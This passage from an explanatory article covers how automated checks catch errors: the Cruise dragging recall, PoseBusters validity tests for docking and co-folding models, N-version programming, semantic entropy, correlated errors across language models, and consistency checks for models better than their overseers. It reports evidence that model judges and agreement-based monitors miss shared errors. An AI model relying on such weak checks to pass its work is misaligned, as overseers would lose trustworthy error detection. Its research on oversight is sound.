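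The other check would compare the supposed side impact with other sensor data. One of the car's left-hand cameras recorded the dragging. About six hours after the accident, a Cruise engineer noted that the car's video moved vertically, as it might if the car were driving over something. It is unknown whether software could have recognized either sign in time.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to update their software. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the updated software keeps a car stationary in similar cases. If the software recognizes such a case, the car no longer drags a person forward to get out of traffic.

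## Predicted drug poses that obey chemistry

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Chemists who design them want to know a candidate molecule's *pose*, meaning its position, orientation and shape when bound. Measuring a pose usually requires growing a crystal of the protein and molecule together and examining it with X-rays, so programs often predict poses instead. The small molecule is called the *ligand*, and fitting it into a known protein structure is called *docking*.

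Public archives hold thousands of measured poses, so researchers can check whether each predicted pose is physically possible and whether it is close to the measured one. Together, the two results give a catch rate, which the studies of driving systems seldom reported.

Researchers usually measure closeness by the *root-mean-square deviation* (RMSD). If the n atoms of the ligand, leaving out hydrogens, are distances d₁ to dₙ from their measured positions, then

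RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n].

By convention, a pose is accurate if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å), slightly more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. Because RMSD is an average, it can hide a large error in one part of the pose. If 24 atoms are off by 0.5 Å and one is off by 5 Å, the RMSD is only 1.1 Å.

### The PoseBusters checks

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a set of automatic checks for such errors. A pose is *valid* if it passes all of them. These are the main ones:

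| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Identity | The molecule has the same atoms and bonds as the one the user entered |
| Chirality | Groups around an atom have the specified left- or right-handed arrangement |
| Bond lengths and angles | None is more than 25% outside the normal range |
| Flat rings | Every atom of an aromatic ring is within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Internal clashes | No two unbonded atoms are more than 30% closer than the normal minimum |
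| Internal energy | The energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the molecule |
| Distance from the protein | No ligand atom is closer to a protein atom than 75% of their combined radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein |

The team set the limits so that nearly all the measured structures in their two test sets would pass. An earlier study used an energy limit of 7, and about 5% of measured ligands failed it. With the team's limit of 100, only one measured structure in each set fails. The checks are therefore close to hard constraints, but the loose limits also let more strained poses through.

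No check compares the pose with where the molecule actually binds, so a well-formed ligand can pass them all even if it is upside down in the pocket or in the wrong pocket.

### Learned and classical methods in 2023

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning methods and two classical ones. The older of their two test sets, Astex, has 85 complexes (each a protein with its ligand), many of which the deep-learning methods had seen in training. The team also built a new set of 308 complexes that none of the methods had trained on. The table adds accuracy figures for the new set, taken from *TEMPL*, a later comparison.

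| Method | Astex: accurate | Astex: accurate and valid | New set: accurate | New set: accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina (classical) | 58% | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| DiffDock (learned) | 72% | 47% | 38% | 12% |
| Uni-Mol (learned) | 45% | 12% | 22% | Almost none |
| TankBind (learned) | 59% | 6% | 16% | Almost none |

DiffDock had the highest accuracy on Astex, but a third of its accurate poses there were invalid, as were about two thirds of its accurate poses on the new set. The learned methods tended to fail different checks. TankBind often got the chirality wrong, while Uni-Mol produced bonds of impossible lengths.

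Some of these faults are easy to repair. The team used a standard physics program to shift the ligand's atoms towards lower energy while keeping the protein fixed. In one case this flattened the bent rings in a Uni-Mol pose and reduced its RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. The repair made many more of the learned methods' poses valid, but DiffDock, the best of them, still did worse than the classical methods. Shifting atoms to nearby positions can straighten a molecule but is unlikely to move it to the right pocket, so the repair presumably also helps some wrong poses pass the checks.

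### Valid or not, accurate or not

To calculate how many inaccurate poses the checks catch, we need to know how many poses are valid, how many are accurate and how many are both. *Decoding the limits of deep learning in molecular docking for drug discovery* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives all three for several newer methods. Its percentages are consistent with 428 complexes, the size of an earlier version of the PoseBusters set, so we can convert them into counts. SurfDock is a learned method, Glide SP is a classical one, and Interformer-Energy combines a classical search with a learned score.

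| | SurfDock | Interformer-Energy | Glide SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and accurate | 168 | 198 | 248 |
| Valid but inaccurate | 28 | 110 | 171 |
| Invalid but accurate | 163 | 57 | 0 to 9 |
| Invalid and inaccurate | 69 | 63 | 0 to 9 |
| Catch rate | 71% | 36% | At most 5% |
| False alarm rate | 49% | 22% | At most 3.5% |
| Residual error rate | 14% | 36% | 41% |

Only nine of Glide's poses were invalid. The article's text doesn't give Glide's accuracy on its own, so some figures in the last column are ranges or upper limits.

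The same checks caught 71% of SurfDock's inaccurate poses and almost none of Glide's. Classical docking programs such as Glide generally rotate only the bonds that can turn freely, and their scores penalize clashes with the protein, so their poses already avoid most of the faults that PoseBusters checks for, much as PULSE's faces already matched the small photo. About 99% of Glide's poses passed the checks for clashes with the protein and its neighbouring molecules, compared with 48% of SurfDock's. A pass is useful evidence that a SurfDock pose is accurate, since the error rate is 23% among all its poses and 14% among those that pass. Glide's error rate is about 41% in both groups.

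Glide's lower catch rate doesn't make it the worse tool. A chemist who kept only valid poses would get 248 accurate and 171 inaccurate ones from Glide, compared with 168 accurate and 28 inaccurate ones from SurfDock.

The false alarm rates depend on what counts as a correct pose. SurfDock's 163 invalid but accurate poses are in roughly the right place, though most probably contain a physical fault. If we count such poses as wrong, the checks have no false alarms by definition, and the catch rates become 89% for SurfDock, 52% for Interformer-Energy and 5% for Glide. The residual error rates stay the same.

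The checks wrongly reject a few accurate poses. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) shows examples in which the ligand binds to a metal ion. The checks reject these because the atoms are unusually close together.

### Models that predict the protein too

Docking starts from a known protein structure. *Co-folding* models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the protein and the ligand together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 was accurate on 80.5% of the 308 PoseBusters complexes, and on 93.2% when the pocket was specified. Learned docking has also improved. *SigmaDock* (2025) reports beating the classical methods on both of Buttenschoen's test sets, so the 2023 ranking is out of date.

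High scores on this benchmark may depend heavily on memorization. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found that 87% of the benchmark's complexes closely resemble ones in the models' training data. They built a larger benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 structures released after the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. For each structure, they measured how closely the ligand's pose and pocket resembled any in the training data.

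All four models became less accurate as the complexes became less familiar. Glide did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes when it had the measured protein structure, so the unfamiliar ones were not inherently harder. On familiar complexes, copying the pose of the most similar training example did almost as well as AlphaFold 3.

The validity checks did not reveal this decline. Among accurate predictions, 67% were valid for less familiar complexes and 72% for more familiar ones, a difference within the margin of error. The team saw no general link between validity and familiarity. A chemist who moved to a new kind of target would therefore see about the same pass rate, even though more of the poses were wrong.

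Developers can also raise the pass rate without making predictions more accurate. Boltz-1x is a version of the co-folding model Boltz-1 that uses physical rules to steer each pose away from clashes and other faults as it forms. Škrinjar and colleagues found that it corrected most of the invalid poses but was no more accurate than Boltz-1. The checks must therefore catch a smaller share of its wrong poses. The steering is still useful, because a chemist can't do much with a correctly placed molecule that has the wrong chirality.

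Rewarding validity during a search has a similar limitation. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes AI drug-design agents whose reward can include the share of PoseBusters checks a molecule passes. The program removes the ligand from the predicted complex and applies 12 checks to it alone, so the ligand's position in the protein does not affect this part of the reward. Every molecule passed at least ten of the 12 checks, so this part also varied little between molecules.

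Co-folding can still work well on new ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 measured structures of one viral enzyme. Three co-folding models placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of its measured position in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a classical docking program. This test is easier than RMSD because a correctly centred ligand can still be upside down.

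### Altered binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether predictions respond to changes that should weaken or prevent binding. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged parts of the protein's binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The team changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models.

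When the team replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, the pocket lost most of its ability to hold ATP. All four models still put ATP in much the same position, with no obvious clashes. When the team filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, most of the predictions still favoured it, and several contained severe clashes. A validity check could catch those clashes, but it isn't designed to reject a ligand in an empty pocket.

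The glycine result is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because ATP could plausibly bind to that version of the protein. In physical simulations, ATP was bound to it 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the original protein. ATP never stayed bound in the pocket filled with bulky amino acids.

In a clearer example, the team replaced ATP's negative tail with one to three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With one group, all four models predicted nearly the same pose as before. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it. None of these predictions had clashes or distorted bonds, but in the simulations the altered ligands never stayed bound. PoseBusters would probably accept such poses, since it doesn't test whether the charges of the ligand and pocket attract or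 repel.

Nobody measured these altered complexes in a laboratory, so the evidence that the poses are wrong comes from simulation and basic chemistry. Masters and colleagues suggest that the models behave this way because most co-folding models look up related proteins and use them as input, and changing a few amino acids probably brings up the same relatives.

### What confidence scores add

Co-folding models also estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. A common score, ipTM, estimates how accurately the model has placed the ligand relative to the protein. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) studied this score for seven models, each of which made 25 predictions per complex.

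The score hardly helped to choose among the 25 poses. In about three quarters of cases the choice made no difference, because all 25 were right or all 25 were wrong. In the rest, picking the pose with the highest ipTM gave an accurate one 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. *Pyrite* (2026) similarly reports that neither the confidence of three co-folding models nor a physics-based estimate of binding energy was much better than chance at ranking poses.

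Confidence is more useful for deciding which complexes to trust. For each complex, Broster and colleagues discarded the invalid poses and kept the remaining pose with the highest confidence. Among these selected poses, an accurate one had a higher ipTM than an inaccurate one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the highest-scoring tenth of complexes, 92% of the selected poses were accurate, compared with 27% in the lowest-scoring tenth.

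The validity checks were almost no help in deciding whether to give up on a complex. All 25 poses failed them for 6.2% of complexes overall and for 5.5% of those where every pose was in the right place, so a chemist who gave up whenever no pose passed would reject good predictions nearly as often as bad ones.

A confidence threshold set for one model doesn't carry over to another. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the best cut-off for separating accurate from inaccurate poses was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. A high-confidence prediction can also leave the ligand in place after changes that should disrupt binding. Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Of the predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52%, depending on the alteration, still put the ligand within 2 Å of its original position. The figure for the unaltered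 proteins was 78%.

Broster and colleagues got better results by measuring how closely the model's 25 poses agreed instead of using its confidence. An accurate pose had a higher agreement score than an inaccurate one about 87% of the time. Among the tenth of complexes with the least agreement, only 6% of the chosen poses were accurate, so low agreement was a much better warning than low confidence. But all 25 poses can share the same error. When all 25 were within 0.5 Å of one another, 7% of them were still wrong.

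## Answers on which programs or models agree

Developers can use agreement between attempts to check many outputs besides drug poses. They can ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and distrust the answer if the replies differ. But matching replies can all contain the same mistake.

When a developer compares system A with system B, the share of A's errors that the comparison misses is

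P(B is wrong, given that A is wrong) × P(their answers match, given that both are wrong).

If B is wrong on 30% of the questions that A gets wrong, and half of those wrong answers match, comparing their answers misses 15% of A's errors. Published studies often report only one of these two rates, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

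Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, a method from 1978, programmers write N versions of a program separately. A computer runs them all on the same input and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 had two programs for the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much.

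The method can greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would then both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, doubted that versions fail independently, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult even when they work alone.

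To test it, they had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

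Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Voting among three versions still reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. The average version failed on 702 of the million inputs, and Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions fail together on about 37.

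Comparing two randomly chosen versions would also have caught at least 98% of one version's failures, because the other failed on the same input only about 2% of the time. But some pairs were much worse. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the other university, failed on every one of them. Comparing these two would have missed all of version 8's failures unless they produced different wrong results on some of those inputs.

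The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost equal cosines, so rounding can erase the difference. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees as well as zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

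Knight and Leveson suggest that faults unique to one version may be easier for compilers and tests to catch, which would leave mostly shared faults in the finished programs. If so, agreement is a weaker check on programs that have passed tests than on untested ones.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It concludes that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless.

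Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall compared voting with self-checks in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). They asked 24 programmers to add checks to existing versions of the missile program. These checks revealed faults that comparing 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, probably because they could examine values inside a running program, while voting compares only the results. On 100,000 new inputs, the two methods found the same number of faults, but not the same faults. Many self-checks raised false alarms, and some programmers wrote much better checks than others.

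N-version programming remained rare because each extra version cost roughly as much to write as the first. AI models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the technique again.

### Ten answers to one question

Asking a language model the same question again takes even less work. A model picks each word partly at random, so its answers can vary. If it has no firm basis for an answer, it may produce a different made-up one each time.

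Counting different wordings doesn't measure this well, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure how much the meaning varies:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can make this judgement.
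3. Calculate each group's share p of the answers. The simplest version of the method counts answers, and the full version weights each one by the probability the model gave it.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, by adding up p ln p over all the groups and reversing the sign. A high value means that the answers disagree.

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

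| Ten answers | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different cities | 0.1 each | 2.30 |
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Canberra every time, in ten different wordings | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney every time | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score because each contains a single group, and ln 1 is 0. Taking 100 samples instead of ten wouldn't help if the model said Sydney in all of them.

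The program can also group answers wrongly. The team's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), describes a case where it separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year, so a consistent model looked uncertain. In another case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The post estimates that the whole method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

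Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for *confabulations*, wrong answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, and never claimed that it would catch other errors. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that the method can't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how the method performs on such mistakes. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and 15 random samples. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the mistake a *self-consistent error*. If a wrong answer varied in meaning, they called it an inconsistent error.

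They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, and scored each detection method by its *AUROC*. For semantic entropy, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Inconsistent errors: science, trivia | Self-consistent errors: science, trivia |
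|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.46, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.48, 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.36, 0.45 |

Most scores for self-consistent errors are below 0.5. These errors have little or no entropy by definition, while a model sometimes varies its answer to a question it gets right. Right answers can therefore look slightly more doubtful than these errors.

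A method based on disagreement between samples was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, because they are defined as errors on which the samples agree. But methods that don't compare samples, such as asking the model whether its own answer is true, also did worse on these errors. Across nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

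This could be one reason catch rates fall as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones per 100 questions, while a large model makes 10 of each. Even a perfect test for disagreement would catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the large model's. The large model would still be the better choice, because it gives more right answers and both models leave 10 errors undetected.

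Common misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors because they appear often in training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

### Agreement in more capable models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides evidence on whether the pattern holds for larger commercial models. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected for a course, mostly from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students asked each question 50 times. Ding also ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions.

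The table shows what would happen if a developer accepted the most common answer only when at least 80% of the samples agreed. All the questions come from GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's figures.

| Model | Wrong before the check | Accepted | Residual error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
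| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 88% | 36% | 25% | 3% |

The check was least useful for the largest model in each family. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on these questions, but its answers agreed more often, so more of its errors passed the check. Opus 4.7 was wrong on 42% of all questions and on 36% of those where its answers agreed.

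Part of this agreement arises because a model can favour a position in the list of options, regardless of the content there. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The model chose the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Developers who use multiple-choice questions can therefore change the order of the options between samples to expose some errors that plain repetition would miss.

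Ding's results have some weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact version of each model. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make some right answers count as confident mistakes. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, and the two models were equally accurate.

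Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning with Qwen3, an open model whose users can switch the reasoning on or off. The model is the same in both modes, so a difference in its errors can't come from its size or training data.

Althoubi asked two sizes of the model every question in five test sets eight times, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, and three of those five are "12" and two are "15", four of the ten possible pairs of wrong answers match, so the chance is 40%.

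This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on competition maths problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA. The questions that a model gets wrong with reasoning are probably harder, and this might have explained the increase, so Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. One comparison had too few such questions to include, and the chance was still higher with reasoning in the other nine.

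Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by repeating the question. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

### Asking a different model

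A second model that tends to make different mistakes could catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

They used this difference to build a better detector. A *probe* is a small program that learns from labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal activity. They gave each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activity, and combined the two predictions. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same set of questions, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they tested on a different set.

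The gain seems to come largely from using a more capable second model. On science questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered, its own probe scored 0.825. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the first model at all.

Studies of more models found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, which had 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

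These figures don't contradict Tan's 9.6%, because they measure different things. Suppose model A always gives the same wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and a developer asks model B the same questions several times:

| Model B's answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 70 |
| Wrong, but different from A's | 12 |
| Usually the same wrong answer as A's | 8 |
| Always the same wrong answer as A's | 10 |

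Tan's measure gives 10%, because B always repeats A's error on ten of the 100 questions. Kim's measure gives 60%, because B's usual answer matches A's on 18 of the 30 questions that both get wrong. A developer who compared the models' usual answers would miss 18% of A's errors. The question format also matters, because two models are more likely to choose the same wrong option out of three than to write the same wrong answer to an open-ended question.

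Ding's data give a rough idea of the combined effect for more capable models. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models answered the same 46 GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1 was probably wrong on about 24 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on ten of these, and Opus 4.7 on six. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Sonnet would therefore catch about 60% of its errors, and comparing it with Opus about 75%. Both rates are much higher than the 29% from comparing GPT-4.1 with itself, although the numbers are small. Still, GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions, and six to ten of those shared answers were wrong.

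### Which models share errors

Kim and colleagues found that choosing a model from another company does little to avoid shared errors. On the leaderboard of 71 models, two models from the same company matched on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the team knew of no public connection between them.

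Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree often simply because both are usually right. The team therefore calculates

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. On questions with four options, two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.2. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.

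Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the overlap in models' errors. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, researchers count this as a shared error. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. They are unlikely to account for all the overlap, but figures for the most accurate models probably overstate it.

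Shared errors also affect models that grade other models' answers. A judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would give the same wrong answer itself, so the judges in Kim and colleagues' tests overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges favoured similar models even after the team controlled for accuracy.

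### Larger panels

If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that three models with about this accuracy were right only 82.9% of the time when they voted on how to settle bets about real events. They often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading, and a fourth model reading the same evidence might well fail too.

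*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but that model could not be identified from the vote. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Models' forecasting errors also overlap strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

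*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between LLMs can select right answers better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. But in the paper's mathematical model, each question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which an LLM that errs chooses with probability s. As s increases, the whole panel agrees on that answer more often, and no measure of agreement can then reveal the error.

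A developer can reduce the overlap in errors by choosing less similar models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open one, it was only 0.07. But the panels with the most independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority votes, presumably because the weaker models also made more mistakes.

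## Logical consistency where nobody knows the answer

Comparing several models' answers to one question won't reveal a mistake they all make. A developer can instead ask one model several questions whose answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so the developer can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing how good Argentina is.

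Consistency checks help people oversee a model that is better at a task than they are. These people can't mark the model's answers, but they may still know how the right answers must relate to one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns such knowledge into tests. Each test is a hard constraint on a group of answers, so a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one.

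### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play far better than people, so people can't reliably judge an engine's rating of a single position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched were different.

| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Cases | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
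|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

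Large violations are rare, but a program that evolved positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many large violations of the rotation rule as random sampling did. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the number of violations only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

None of these figures measures the share of wrong ratings that the checks catch, because nobody knows how many ratings are wrong. An engine that only counted each side's pieces would always satisfy the consistency rules for rotating the board and swapping the players, but it would play badly.

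Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models about future events. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | Rewording changes nothing | Records and totals move only one way over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
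| GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question too | 2.9% | 17.3% | Not tested | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The rates in that column are high partly because the team took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as a violation. The bottom row shows that a prompt designed to fix one kind of inconsistency didn't reduce the others.

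The legal tests included bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo. The team took the records of 1,560 suspects and made altered versions that were clearly better or worse, for example by adding earlier crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

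### A guaranteed betting profit

Violations of different rules are hard to compare, and a serious one is hard to tell from a rounding error. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them on one scale by calculating how much money a trader could make from each.

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.6 as well. If the model were willing to buy $1 bets at those prices, a trader could sell it both bets for $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents. If the prices stayed fixed, the trader could repeat this any number of times, so even a tiny inconsistency would yield an unlimited profit.

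Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. In the example, the trader's best choice is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. If A happens, the bets on A and "not A" together pay

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

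If A doesn't happen, the two bets exchange results and the total is the same. The trader is certain to make 4.1 cents. In general, if the model gives A the probability a and "not A" the probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

which is zero when a + b = 1.

The team counted a profit of one cent or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to a one-cent profit. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached that threshold on 58% of the pairs made from prediction-market questions.

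### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on several models, using events that happened after the models' training data ended, so they could compare each model's consistency with its *Brier score*. This score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with larger violations tended to make less accurate forecasts.

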